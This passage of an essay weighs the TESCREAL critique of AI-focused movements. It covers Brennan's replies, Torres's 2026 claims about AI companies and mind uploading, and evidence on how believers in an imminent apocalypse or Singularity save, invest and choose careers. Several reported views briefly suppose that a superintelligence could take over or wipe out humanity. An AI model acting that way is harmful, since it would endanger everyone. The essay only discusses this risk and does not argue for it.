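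Ozy Brennan, who wrote the Asterisk article on the acronym, denies that people in these movements act on such arithmetic. Philosophers call this kind of argument "Pascal's mugging" and generally treat it as a paradox to solve. People who worry about AI usually believe the danger is large and will arrive within decades, so they don't need 10⁵⁸ future people to justify their concern. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI might kill everyone in 30 years. People who see no such risk may worry more about climate change.

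Brennan also argues that caring about the far future can make climate change more important. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Someone who counts every future generation might think that risk high enough to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for a ban because they think other dangers are greater, which again is a belief about facts.

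Brennan's reply is persuasive about people's motives, but it doesn't help the workers in Kenya. Their treatment is still weak evidence for the thesis, because companies in many industries give unpleasant work to badly paid contractors without any theory of the far future. The wish to save money may explain this case too.

Other critics object to the grouping itself. Brennan accepts that the acronym points to some shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think AI will greatly shape the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said he has never met a cosmist. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the thesis a conspiracy theory that overlooks the progressive wing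 of each philosophy. The IEET's 2013 survey is evidence for the critics' objection, since many of the transhumanists surveyed did not support Singularitarianism.

Gebru treats the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse as two forms of the same outlook, but they affect other work very differently. A person who expects AI to cure cancer soon has a reason to leave cancer research to AI. Yudkowsky has no such reason, because he wants to halt AI development, which would postpone any cure that depends on superintelligence.

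Torres now puts more weight on what would happen if the AI companies succeeded. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) calls TESCREAL the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley and says that the leading AI companies began as attempts to realise it, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Torres argues that if a company built a superintelligence that shared this worldview, digital posthumans would probably replace our species. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and knows many of its leading figures, so the account is valuable on what members believed, but less so on why investors and engineers from outside the movement joined the AI race.

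In 2017 Altman wrote that people might survive superintelligence by merging with machines. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would be able to upload themselves. Torres is sure that billionaires would keep this escape for themselves, and cites their gated communities and bunkers as evidence of how they treat everyone else. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) says that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over. Torres cites no poll, but most people probably don't want this. About 15 academics and activists are discussing an institute to oppose the movement, according to *Humor and Dread* (Torres, 2026).

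These are reasonable worries about power, but they also concern a technology that does not exist yet. Torres and Yudkowsky now both warn that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and want people to take that risk seriously today.

### What believers do with their time and money

An experiment on believers in the Rapture shows how researchers could test whether hope in the Singularity leads people to neglect present problems. The American preacher Harold Camping predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economist Ned Augenblick and his colleagues offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Almost all of them took the $5. Most members of another church, who did not expect the world to end that month, were willing to wait for much smaller sums.

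Yudkowsky has made a similar choice. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people were still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030. His colleague Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Both men seem to act on their beliefs, but they expect a disaster and are not waiting passively for rescue.

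Evidence about larger groups is mostly indirect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish pointed out that people have less reason to save if they expect to be very rich or dead soon. If many people believed either, saving would fall and interest rates would rise. Long-term rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets did not expect such a change within about 30 years. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term American rates fell on average after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas less saving would have raised them. We can't infer from either result how a small group of committed believers behaved, and both results predate the advances of 2026.

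Investors have put a lot of money into AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why society is betting the economy on "cult-like beliefs". Her main example is Musk's SpaceX, which is worth more than $2 trillion and sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the claim that superintelligence is near. But people can buy the shares because they expect the price to rise, without believing that AI will solve all of humanity's problems. Buying them would be strange for someone who thought money would soon stop mattering.

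The clearest changes are in careers. In 2025 the advice charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, decided to concentrate on helping people make AGI go well, because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030. Some of its readers who might have worked on poverty or animal welfare have presumably gone into AI instead. Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders still divide their money between present and future problems, and that some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.
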